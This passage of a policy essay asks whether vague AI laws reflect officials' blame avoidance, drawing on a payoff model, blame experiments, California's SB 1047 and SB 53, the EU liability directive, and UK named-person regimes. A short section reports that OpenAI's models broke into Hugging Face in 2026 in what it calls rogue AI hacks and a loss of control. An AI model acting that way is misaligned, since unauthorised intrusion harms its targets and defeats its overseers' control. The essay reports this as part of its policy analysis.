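In the bailout case, the amount of blame stayed about the same (the drop from 112 to 89 wasn't statistically significant), but much of it moved from governments to the bank. Some governments contributed to this shift, as when Germany's finance minister publicly criticised the bank's actions. In the border case, governments received a similar share of the blame as before, but there was far less blame overall. Newspapers still covered the suffering of migrants at sea, but they increasingly treated it as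 outside the EU's responsibility. Governments didn't try to blame the Libyans, because hardly anyone was blaming the governments.

Two cases can't settle the matter. Both crises eased over time, which might have reduced blame regardless of who had the task. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that this should have affected both cases in the same way, and it didn't. That is reasonable, but newspaper coverage may fade sooner for some crises than for others. The sample also leaves out Greece and Italy, where these policies had some of their greatest effects.

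An AI company is outside the government and often beyond its day-to-day control. The researchers expect delegating to such an agent to both shift and obscure blame, but they didn't test that combination. They also stress that delegation protects a government from blame, whatever its reasons. A ministry that hires a company only because its own staff can't build a fraud detector gets the same protection as one that wanted a scapegoat.

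### A model of the official's choice

A simple model shows when these incentives would lead an official to name somebody. A minister is choosing the wording of a law on AI in emergency services, and cares only about her own public approval. Clear rules earn her some credit now. If a serious incident happens while she is in office, she loses approval. Her expected result is:

**credit − (probability of an incident × blame she receives)**

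Every number here is invented. The chance of an incident is 20% however the document is worded, and credit and blame are measured in points of approval.

| Wording of the law | Credit | Blame if an incident happens | Expected blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "those involved should ensure safety" | 1 | 20 | 4 | −3 |
| Makes an agency in her own ministry answer | 4 | 45 | 9 | −5 |
| Makes the company that built the system answer, without naming a regulator | 4 | 10 | 2 | +2 |
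| Makes the company answer to a regulator in her own ministry | 4 | 40 | 8 | −4 |

Compared with vague wording, naming the public agency gives the minister three more points of credit but adds five points of expected blame, because everyone would know which office had failed, and that office reports to her. Naming the company gives her the same credit and lowers her expected blame by two points, because she can join the public in demanding answers from it.

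An experiment in the Netherlands supports the assumption that a company can shield a public body from blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,483 people about discrimination by public bodies. Participants held a public body more responsible for a discriminatory algorithm if it had developed the algorithm in-house than if outsiders had.

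A law that names only the company leaves it with nobody to answer to. In the last row, the law adds a regulator, which makes the minister's position worse because people will ask why her inspectors didn't notice if the company fails. Her best choice is therefore a text that names those who do the work but omits the forum they answer to, a pattern found in many of the documents above.

The order depends on the numbers, and some plausible changes reverse it:

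- **A less likely incident.** Below a 12% chance of an incident, naming the agency beats vague wording, because the extra credit outweighs the extra blame.
- **A rule that works.** If naming the agency makes its staff more careful and cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, the minister's result improves from −5 to −2.75, slightly better than vague wording. Vagueness pays only if she thinks that clear duties prevent few incidents, or that they'll prevent them after she has left office.
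- **An independent regulator.** Suppose the company answers to a regulator outside the minister's control, which absorbs half of the 40 points of blame. Her result is then 0, also better than vague wording.
- **An agency that takes the blame itself.** If the agency's own director absorbs a third of the 45 points, the minister ends up at −2, and naming the agency pays.

The blame explanation also has a weakness. In the model, naming a company gives the minister her best result, so a minister who only wanted to avoid blame would always place duties on AI developers. But most of the governments in the twenty-jurisdiction study place few binding duties on them. Something else must be holding those governments back, such as opposition from the companies or a lack of legal power.

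### Why security might be a safer subject

The same reasoning could explain why officials might prefer to write about security. None of these researchers tested this, so it is an inference from their work.

A promise of protection should be popular if voters worry more about losses than gains. The promise "we will defend hospitals against AI-enabled attacks" addresses a loss that people can picture. It also doesn't have to imply that the government has done anything wrong, whereas "we will compensate patients harmed by our triage software" does imply that.

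Security incidents also tend to have an outside culprit. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a water company, the public can blame the criminals, but if a benefits office's own software wrongly stops 3,000 disability payments, there is no attacker to blame. In the model, a security promise might earn the minister 3 points of credit, and a successful attack might bring 15 points of blame instead of 20. With the same 20% risk, the minister's result is 0, compared with −3 for the vague safety law.

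Secrecy may also help her. Governments have good reasons to keep some security work confidential, such as a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. But if the results stay secret, members of parliament can't easily find out whether the testers missed something. Hinterleitner and Sager note that low visibility makes a policy less likely to become a political issue. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues add that private and foreign agents usually have to disclose less than public bodies, so a government that uses a private contractor for security tests gains further protection from blame.

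This strategy can backfire. A government that has promised to stop attacks is likely to be asked why it failed to stop one, and politicians who are closely involved in a policy find it harder to distance themselves from a bad result. If a leak then reveals that officials knew of the weakness, they'll have to explain the secrecy as well as the attack.

If the account is right, documents should discuss attacks and misuse more than systems that fail by themselves. The evidence for this is weak. US federal documents mention the security of AI systems more often than a lack of capability or robustness, but seldom discuss it in depth. An official who wants credit for caring about security without taking on a duty might mention it briefly, but so might one who had little to say. The twenty-jurisdiction study found no special emphasis on security, but it excluded defence, where such language would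 be most common.

### Whether voters punish more than they reward

Weaver's argument depends on voters reacting more strongly to harm than to benefits. In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) tested this on changes to pensions and unemployment benefits in Britain and Denmark. They recorded every cut and expansion the two countries legislated, from 1946 in Britain and 1957 in Denmark until 2014. They compared these with the government's average poll support in the following year, allowing for the state of the economy and the government's time in office.

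Voters did punish cuts. One cut to British pensions cost the government about 1.2 percentage points of support. But one expansion of pensions gained it about 0.7 points, and the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. For British unemployment benefits the imbalance ran the other way: an expansion gained 2.3 points, while a cut cost only 0.6. Danish pension expansions gained 0.9 points and cuts cost 0.4, again with no significant difference. In none of the four comparisons did voters punish cuts significantly more than they rewarded expansions. (Danish unemployment benefits were the odd case, because the government seemed to lose support when it expanded them.)

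This is a serious problem for the simple version of Weaver's theory. If credit is worth as much as blame, a minister has a good reason to write popular rules and put her name to them.

Lee and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their results with negativity bias. Politicians may publicize expansions and hide cuts in technical changes that few voters notice. Voters could then dislike cuts more but notice fewer of them. If so, voters' equal reactions to expansions and cuts would suggest that blame avoidance works. The polling data can't show whether this happened.

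AI rules also differ from pensions in that their benefits are harder to see, which supports Weaver's argument. A pensioner sees the extra money in her bank account, but nobody sees the accident that a safety rule prevented, so naming an accountable party may earn less credit than raising a pension. Lee and colleagues studied only pensions and unemployment benefits, so their results don't show whether voters would judge AI regulation differently.

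### Leaders who accept blame

A politician may do better by accepting responsibility than by avoiding it. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) reports survey experiments in which participants read about an elected executive who, after a crisis, either accepted responsibility or blamed somebody else. Accepting responsibility protected public support better than blaming others, apparently because it made the executive look like a stronger leader.

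If ministers know this, they have less reason to fear a law that makes them answerable. But the experiments are about what leaders say after a crisis, so they apply mostly to reactive blame avoidance. Miller and Reeves also found that leaders are better off without a crisis, so leaders still have a reason to keep an incident from becoming one.

A vague law also lets a minister choose when to accept blame. She can apologise for a small failure that she has already fixed and look decisive, but after a disaster that kills forty people, she can point out that the law didn't specify who was in charge. A law that made her answer to a parliamentary committee in both cases would remove that choice. An apology that she is free to withhold isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum can demand it.

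### Whether machines absorb blame

Officials might also hope that the public will blame the AI system itself. Experiments give mixed results on whether this works.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise her first. Across two American samples totaling 2,765 participants, people blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale when she followed the algorithm's advice. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't lower the blame they gave the judge. The increase was small, and it disappeared in a follow-up study with new participants. In that study, some people thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm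 had given up her duty to judge for herself, which may explain why algorithms offer so little protection from blame.

The Dutch experiment by Alon-Barkat and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person, and were more lenient only when the algorithm came from an outside supplier. Outsourcing an algorithm therefore seems to protect a government from blame more than automating the decision does.

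Two other experiments found that machines do reduce blame. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025), a survey of 1,098 Chinese citizens, found that people blamed the government less for an administrative error if AI had made or helped make the decision.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or those of a stand-in would decide another person's payment. The stand-in was another participant for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The people affected could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4. When things went wrong, choosers in the algorithm group received an average bonus of €0.85 if they had relied on their own answers and €1.30 if they had used the algorithm.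 In the group with human stand-ins, the corresponding bonuses were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result is weaker than it looks because Feier and colleagues tested each group separately and didn't report a test of whether the algorithm helped choosers significantly more than the human stand-in did. Participants also didn't act on any incentive to choose the algorithm. They handed the task to it about as often as others handed it to a person, and those who did were mainly people who doubted their own answers.

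People's opinions about responsibility don't always determine whom they punish. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice on whether to act selfishly. They placed slightly more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI adviser, but they didn't punish people who followed the human's advice any less than those who followed the AI's. An official who persuades the public that an algorithm was partly responsible may still lose as many votes.

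Blame placed on a machine may also shift to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation method, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the person using the system instead of the company that had deployed it.

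The jurors couldn't assign fault to a government, so the experiment doesn't show whether officials escape blame in this way. It does suggest that if a vague law doesn't hold the deploying company responsible, some people will blame the family for not checking whether the voice on the phone was real.

### Inferring the motive

Even if vague wording protects officials, they may not have chosen it for that reason. *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz's review of Hood's book, identifies this as a gap in the theory. Researchers can try to learn what officials intended, which is hard to prove, or guess at it from the consequences. A minister who gives AI testing to an expert institute will say that experts do it better, and she may be right. Hood argues that both motives can be present, because the same reform may both protect the minister and improve the testing.

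Anticipatory blame avoidance is also hard to detect when it works very well because, as Hinterleitner and Sager point out, the scandals that would reveal it rarely happen. Officials can benefit from confusing arrangements they inherited, so confusion about who is responsible doesn't prove that anyone designed it.

They suggest two ways to make progress. Researchers can compare fields where failure brings a lot of blame with fields where it brings little, and see whether officials blur responsibility more in the first group. For AI, that might mean comparing government documents on child protection software with those on software for scheduling road repairs. Researchers can also work backwards from a finished arrangement to the decisions that produced it. If an early draft of an AI strategy required a named director to report to parliament every June, and a minister's adviser deleted the line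 with the note "this will come back to bite us", the motive would be fairly clear. But the final text would be the same if a government lawyer had deleted the line because a strategy can't create such a duty.

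## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

At least six causes other than blame avoidance could leave a document without a forum or a consequence. For example, a government lawyer might delete a line because a strategy can't create a legal duty. The third premise holds only if blame avoidance explains the gaps better than these other causes do.

### Six rival explanations

Drafters may not know who can control a risk, or how. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, raised this problem in a July letter about SB 1047, California's first bill on frontier models. It argued that researchers were still working out how to prevent AI catastrophes, so the state might require the wrong measures. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch.

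A law can leave safety measures unspecified and still assign accountability. Anthropic proposed such a law, under which each company would write its own safety plan and share liability if the plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe. Uncertainty therefore better explains why documents omit technical standards than why they don't name an accountable party, except where several firms could have prevented the harm.

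Vague wording can also hold a coalition together. Political scientist Richard Matland's 1995 ambiguity-conflict model sorts policies by how unclear they are and how much people disagree about them. A policy can be unclear about its goals or its means, including which organisation does what. Matland argued that clear goals show people what they stand to lose, so legislators often need some vagueness to pass anything. If half a parliament wants a chatbot's developer to compensate patients and the other half wants the hospital to do it, both halves can vote for a bill that makes "the responsible party" pay. Whoever carries out the policy then has to settle which party that is. Where ambiguity and conflict are both high, Matland expected the result to depend on which local coalition was stronger.

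Governments may also lack the staff to enforce a duty. A regulator with two engineers can't check twenty frontier models, so it would fail if a legislature gave it that job. When California's legislators dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047, Pluribus News reported that this would probably make the bill cheaper.

Companies have an interest in weaker duties. The San Francisco Public Press reported that David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California's legislators, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that lobbyists ask to change "shall" to "may", sometimes at the last moment.

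AI strategies may be vague simply because strategies usually are. A tourism strategy, for example, may be just as vague about who must attract more visitors. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, examined twelve national AI strategies from 2017 to 2019. Governments gave themselves broad roles, such as leading the world in AI or overseeing its adoption, but didn't say clearly how they would perform them. Many also planned expert councils with loosely defined mandates. Radu calls this "functional indetermination" and considers it a deliberate way for governments to keep their options open. But the strategies show only that the roles were left open, not why.

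Documents by people with no office to lose would help to show whether fear of blame causes the vagueness. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, analysed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018, some of them by think tanks and consultancies. The documents called for the state and society to play a larger part, but weren't specific about how to reach agreement or keep vested interests from taking over. If the consultants' documents were as vague as the ministries', convention or uncertainty would explain the vagueness better than fear of blame.

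Existing law may also already assign accountability. In *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, the law firm Reed Smith wrote that ordinary civil liability and the EU's updated rules on defective products, which now cover software, should be enough without a proposed EU directive on AI liability.

Another explanation for the emphasis on security is that the threats are real and security agencies already have the staff and mandates to deal with them. A cybersecurity agency can quickly send a strategy's drafters a briefing on intrusions, while someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm may have no agency to write on their behalf. This explanation fits the US federal documents, which usually covered national security well when they mentioned it. But they covered finance well much less often when they mentioned it, even though finance also has large, experienced regulators,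 so staff and mandates can't be the whole explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations except the last predict vague text, so researchers can't tell them apart by vagueness alone. The explanations differ in the other evidence they predict.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | Where officials understand two technologies equally well, they write more vaguely about the one whose failure would embarrass them more |
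| Technical uncertainty | Duties become more specific as researchers learn more, even if nothing has gone wrong |
| Holding a coalition together | Wording becomes vague on the exact points in dispute, and opponents then support the text |
| Lack of capacity | Drafters cut the duties that cost the state money and restore them when budgets grow |
| Industry lobbying | Cuts match companies' requests, even where they neither protect officials nor save public money |
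| Conventions of strategies | A government's strategies on uncontroversial subjects have the same gaps, but its AI laws don't |
| Reliance on general law | Gaps appear only where victims already have a remedy under older law |
| Real security threats (for the emphasis on security) | Security passages grow after attacks and give tasks to agencies that already have staff and powers |

Passport-photo matching and fertiliser design show how the first two predictions differ. Engineers understand photo matching well, but a false match that led to a wrongful arrest at an airport would make headlines. They may understand much less about an AI model that designs fertilisers, but few voters would notice its errors. Blame avoidance predicts vaguer rules for the passport system, whereas technical uncertainty predicts vaguer rules for the fertiliser model.

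Comparing drafts is often more informative than comparing finished texts. If one draft contains a named duty and the next doesn't, the drafters evidently knew how to write it. Tests based on incidents are harder to interpret because officials both come under more pressure after an accident and learn from it. The clearest test would be an accident that experts had predicted in detail, because if officials named an accountable party only afterwards, new knowledge couldn't be the reason.

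### Two institutes with new names

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to evaluate national security risks and serve as the industry's main contact in government. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

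The British change seems to fit blame avoidance and the explanation based on real threats and existing expertise equally well. As blame avoidance predicts, the institute set aside bias, where a government has no outside attacker to blame. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its staff were already testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks before the renaming, which fits the second explanation.

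Blame avoidance doesn't explain the American case well. The new name doesn't include "security", and an official who feared blame for an AI disaster would have little reason to advertise innovation. A simpler explanation is that a new administration wanted less regulation and said so. Neither institute could compel companies to do anything before or after the change, so the renamings didn't release anyone from a duty to answer. They are evidence of what governments wanted to emphasise, but only weak evidence about accountability.

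### California's two bills

California's drafting history is a better test because duties disappeared from successive versions and some of the people who wanted them removed explained why in writing. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.

The first large cuts to SB 1047 came in August 2024. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division because people worried about "excessive institutional overhead", and they limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with the familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

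Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design. The legislature passed the bill, 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition, and Newsom vetoed it.

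When Wiener tried again in 2025, he left liability out from the start. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that he ended one announcement of the new provisions with "No liability". The July draft of SB 53 was otherwise fairly demanding, with independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. By 5 September, legislators had weakened it twice. A California State Assembly analysis lists the cuts and says they were made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify who wanted which cut.

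| Change between the drafts | Who is on record as wanting it | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| No new state regulator (2024) | Anthropic | An inexperienced agency with wide powers could impose the wrong rules |
| Few penalties before harm occurs (2024) | Anthropic | Companies need room to experiment |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours (2025) | Anthropic, in 2024 | A short deadline distracts the people dealing with the incident |
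| No whistleblower protection for contractors (2025) | Anthropic, in 2024 | The rule would reach thousands of contractors, perhaps even food vendors |
| Maximum fine of $1 million instead of $10 million (2025) | Trade groups objected to steep fines, and still called $1 million excessive | Fines could punish paperwork errors made in good faith |
| No independent audits (2025) | Unnamed opponents | None on record |
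| No liability for harm (2025) | Nobody on record; Anthropic had wanted some liability in 2024 | None on record |

Lobbying explains this pattern best. In August 2024, Anthropic listed the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules among the provisions it had asked to change without success, and SB 53 changed both as requested a year later. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team with concerns that protecting too many insiders would cause bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Lower fines for companies don't save the state money or protect its officials, so neither motive explains them.

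The law doesn't fully match what industry requested, though. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but didn't get it. They also argued that the law should cover any model capable of catastrophe, whatever its developer's size. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. If that was a concession to industry, it must have been for companies other than the ones these groups said they were worried about.

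Technical uncertainty explains this case poorly. Newsom had asked leading AI experts for advice after his veto, and their June 2025 report recommended independent evaluation. The audit requirement was added to SB 53 in July and removed by early September, too soon for new research to have changed anyone's mind. New York's legislature, which had the same knowledge about AI, passed a bill that year with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The Public Press reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, after lobbying by OpenAI and an industry-funded political group.

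Lack of capacity may explain the loss of the Frontier Model Division, but it doesn't explain the later cuts well. SB 53 gave the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General and the Department of Technology new annual reports to write but dropped audits that private firms would have carried out. The first of the later cuts came from the Assembly's appropriations committee, which reviews the cost of bills, but it deliberates in secret.

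California's legislators were bargaining, but not quite in the way that Matland's model describes. They had already voted for tougher versions, passing SB 1047 in both houses and an earlier version of SB 53 in the Assembly's privacy committee, 10–0. They still needed the agreement of the governor, whose office took part in the talks over the late amendments, according to an earlier report by the San Francisco Public Press. Most of the cuts, such as reducing a fine from $10 million to $1 million, also didn't make the text vaguer.

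Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain the cuts either. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. A higher revenue threshold and smaller fines moved the law away from both aims.

The remaining explanation is that officials were avoiding blame. Most of the cuts protected companies rather than officials, and the state bodies ended up with more reports to make. One cut did spare officials a difficult job. The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covered, and the Department of Technology had to make recommendations instead. Nobody is on record asking for this, so it could have come from either side.

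Legislators did avoid blame for the cuts. Two weeks after the amendments, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about who had asked for what. These answers protect a legislator from criticism for weakening a bill, but they don't show that he weakened it to escape criticism for a future AI disaster, as the third premise requires.

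#### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Events in 2026 provided something close to the incident-based test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's final text treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

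In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Experts had been warning about loss of control for years, and the Assembly's 2025 analysis of SB 53 discussed it at length. The incident therefore probably changed the political pressure more than it changed what was known. This counts against technical uncertainty as an explanation, but it doesn't distinguish blame avoidance from lobbying, because the pressure on the governor to act increased at the same time as a leading company dropped its opposition.

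### The EU's withdrawn liability directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, courts could also have presumed a link between the company's fault and what the system did, a link the victim might never be able to prove.

Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a July 2024 version of the proposed AI Liability Directive that increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI. The Commission then abandoned the whole text. In its 2025 work programme, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, it gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and left open the possibility of a new proposal. It formally withdrew the directive in October 2025.

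Several groups had wanted the AI liability directive withdrawn or welcomed its withdrawal. The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary and sought its rejection, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Businesses hoped the withdrawal would simplify a patchwork of AI rules, as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported. US Vice-President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledges that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but says the directive's prospects were already poor.

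Others wanted to continue. Euronews (2025) reported that Axel Voss, the lawmaker in charge of the proposal, warned against dropping it. Kroet (2025) reported that the legal affairs committee planned to ask the Commission for an explanation. Poland, which chaired meetings of the member states in the first half of 2025, had also expressed interest in continuing. So "no foreseeable agreement" was the Commission's forecast, not the result of a failed vote. If the Commission sincerely believed that forecast, disagreement ended the proposal instead of making it vaguer. A liability rule may be harder to keep vague than a strategy, because a judge eventually has to decide who pays.

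The explanation based on general law fits the EU better than California. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers pay for injuries and property damage from defective software without proof of negligence. Under it, a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program would have a remedy, but someone who loses a job offer to a biased hiring program generally wouldn't, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The withdrawal left a gap that shouldn't exist if this explanation were right, although discrimination and data protection law fill part of it.

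Blame avoidance explains this case poorly. In the earlier model of a minister's choice, the safest text held a company accountable without adding a regulator under the minister's control. The liability directive came close to that. It would have relied on victims suing companies, not on new inspectors whose failures could embarrass the Commission. Officials who worried mainly about being blamed for AI accidents should have liked it.

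One reply is that the Commission feared blame for holding back European companies. That is plausible, and California's legislators faced similar warnings about innovation. But if blame for slow growth counts as well as blame for accidents, the theory can explain the presence or absence of almost any duty. It also becomes hard to distinguish from lobbying as an explanation, since companies are usually the ones who threaten to blame officials for slow growth. Anyone testing the theory has to say beforehand which kind of blame officials fear.

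The Commission also kept its position after accidents with AI agents in 2026. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the accidents had revived calls for liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) described a split among the parties that support the Commission's president in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. But the Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

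### Motives that work together

More than one explanation can be true of the same deletion. Suppose a senator removes audits from a bill after a company tells her they are premature. Lobbying started the change, her uncertainty about whether the company was right was a respectable reason for it, and the risk that the governor would veto a bill with audits made it urgent. Without audits, nobody can later ask why the state's approved auditors missed a fault, and this protection from blame may have been her motive or only a side effect. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to know whether she would have kept the audits if the company had never called, or if the governor had promised to sign.

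The third premise is therefore too strong. In California, company opposition and the need for the governor's signature explain more of the lost duties than fear of blame for AI failures does. In the EU, disagreement and reliance on other law also explain more than fear of blame does. But both cases concern laws that place duties on companies. Blame avoidance may matter more in strategies, where the missing duties would fall on the government itself and companies have less reason to object.

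The finished texts can't settle that question. Drafts narrow the possibilities, and letters narrow them further, though their writers choose which reasons to include. The best evidence would be private correspondence from the days when the wording changed. The Public Press requested such records on SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allowed but didn't require it to withhold them.

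## Industries where the law names who must answer

Legislators can specify who must answer when they want to. British law makes bank executives, the owners of tall residential buildings and the companies behind self-driving cars answerable, and most countries with nuclear power do the same for plant operators. These are named-person rules, which require an identified individual or company to answer for a defined risk. Such laws would be hard to explain if officials always gained by not naming anyone, as the second premise holds. Their record also helps test the fourth premise, because if gaps in a text weaken enforcement, precise texts should strengthen it.

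| Rule | Who must answer | Main defence | Heaviest penalty | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (UK, 2016) | An executive, for a written list of responsibilities | Having taken reasonable steps | A fine and a ban from the industry | The 2008 financial crisis |
| Building Safety Act 2022 (England) | Whoever owns or must repair a tall building's shared parts | Having taken all reasonable steps, or a reasonable excuse | Two years in prison | The Grenfell Tower fire |
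| Nuclear liability law (from 1957) | The plant's operator | Very little except war | Compensation, usually up to a cap | Suppliers' and insurers' fear of an accident |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | The company that gets a vehicle authorised as self-driving | For the vehicle's driving, none based on lack of fault | Loss of authorisation, or prison for hiding safety information | The expected arrival of self-driving cars |

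### Bank executives

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's conclusion that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry.

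Anyone taking a top job, such as head of finance or chair of the risk committee, first needs a regulator's approval. Each of these senior managers has a Statement of Responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for. The firm must make somebody responsible for certain areas, including outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers. It also draws up a map of who is in charge of what. In *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, Hickman (2022) describes this as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

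The regime deals with the problem of many hands by assigning responsibility in advance. If a bank's payment system fails, investigators can look up who was responsible for it instead of reconstructing who did what.

A named manager isn't automatically guilty of every failure. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, and they can defend themselves by showing that they did. A 2013 act of Parliament would have required them to prove this, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect, so regulators must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

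#### The failed migration at TSB

In April 2018 the British bank TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved its IT to a new platform. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking broke down almost at once. All 550 branches had problems, some of which lasted for months.

Many organisations were involved in TSB's IT migration. TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, had its IT subsidiary SABIS build and run the platform, and SABIS relied on outside suppliers. But TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the migration programme and for the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

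The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how Abarca handled that responsibility. On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready, though some tests were unfinished. SABIS had based the letter on assurances from its own suppliers, which contained caveats and partly described what the suppliers expected to do. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had examined these assurances critically. In a memo recommending that the migration go ahead, he wrote that he was satisfied the letter could be relied on, but he didn't attach it, and the board never received it. He also hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after smaller launches on the new platform ran into trouble.

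The PRA decided that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It set a penalty of £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. This was the first action for a breach of the conduct rules specific to senior managers, according to the law firm Linklaters. The two regulators had already fined the bank itself £48.65 million, as the Bank of England noted when it announced the penalty.

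In the hypothetical pharmacy chatbot case, everyone could blame someone else. At TSB, the named person couldn't use a supplier's assurance as a defence, because their job included checking whether it was reliable. The rule also covered work passed down a chain of contracts, without a regulator having to pursue every company involved.

It was slow, though. The penalty came in April 2023, five years after the breakdown.

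### Owners of tall buildings

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up combustible cladding that contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. The government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the national health and safety regulator, to review the rules. Her final report, *Building a Safer Future* (2018), found that it was unclear who was responsible for what, and that the building industry's fragmentation made this worse. In 2020 Richard Millett, lead counsel to the public inquiry, complained that the companies behind the refurbishment were on a "merry-go-round of buck-passing".

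Under the Building Safety Act 2022, every occupied residential building in England that is at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall has an "accountable person". This is whoever owns the shared parts of the building or has a legal duty to repair them, usually an organisation such as a property company, council or housing association.

Some buildings have more than one accountable person. Suppose a property company must repair a tower's outer walls and a residents' company must repair its corridors. Each is accountable for its own part, but the one in charge of the structure and exterior is the "principal accountable person" and must register the building. If they can't agree on who that is, a tribunal decides. The act therefore settles in advance who must answer when several organisations are involved, which Bovens's four methods leave open.

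Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take all reasonable steps to prevent them, and explain in a written report how they are doing so. They must also report serious safety events to the Building Safety Regulator. Breaking these duties without a reasonable excuse is a crime if it puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Directors can also be guilty if they consented to the breach or if it resulted from their neglect. The regulator can also ask a tribunal to put somebody else in charge of the building's safety.

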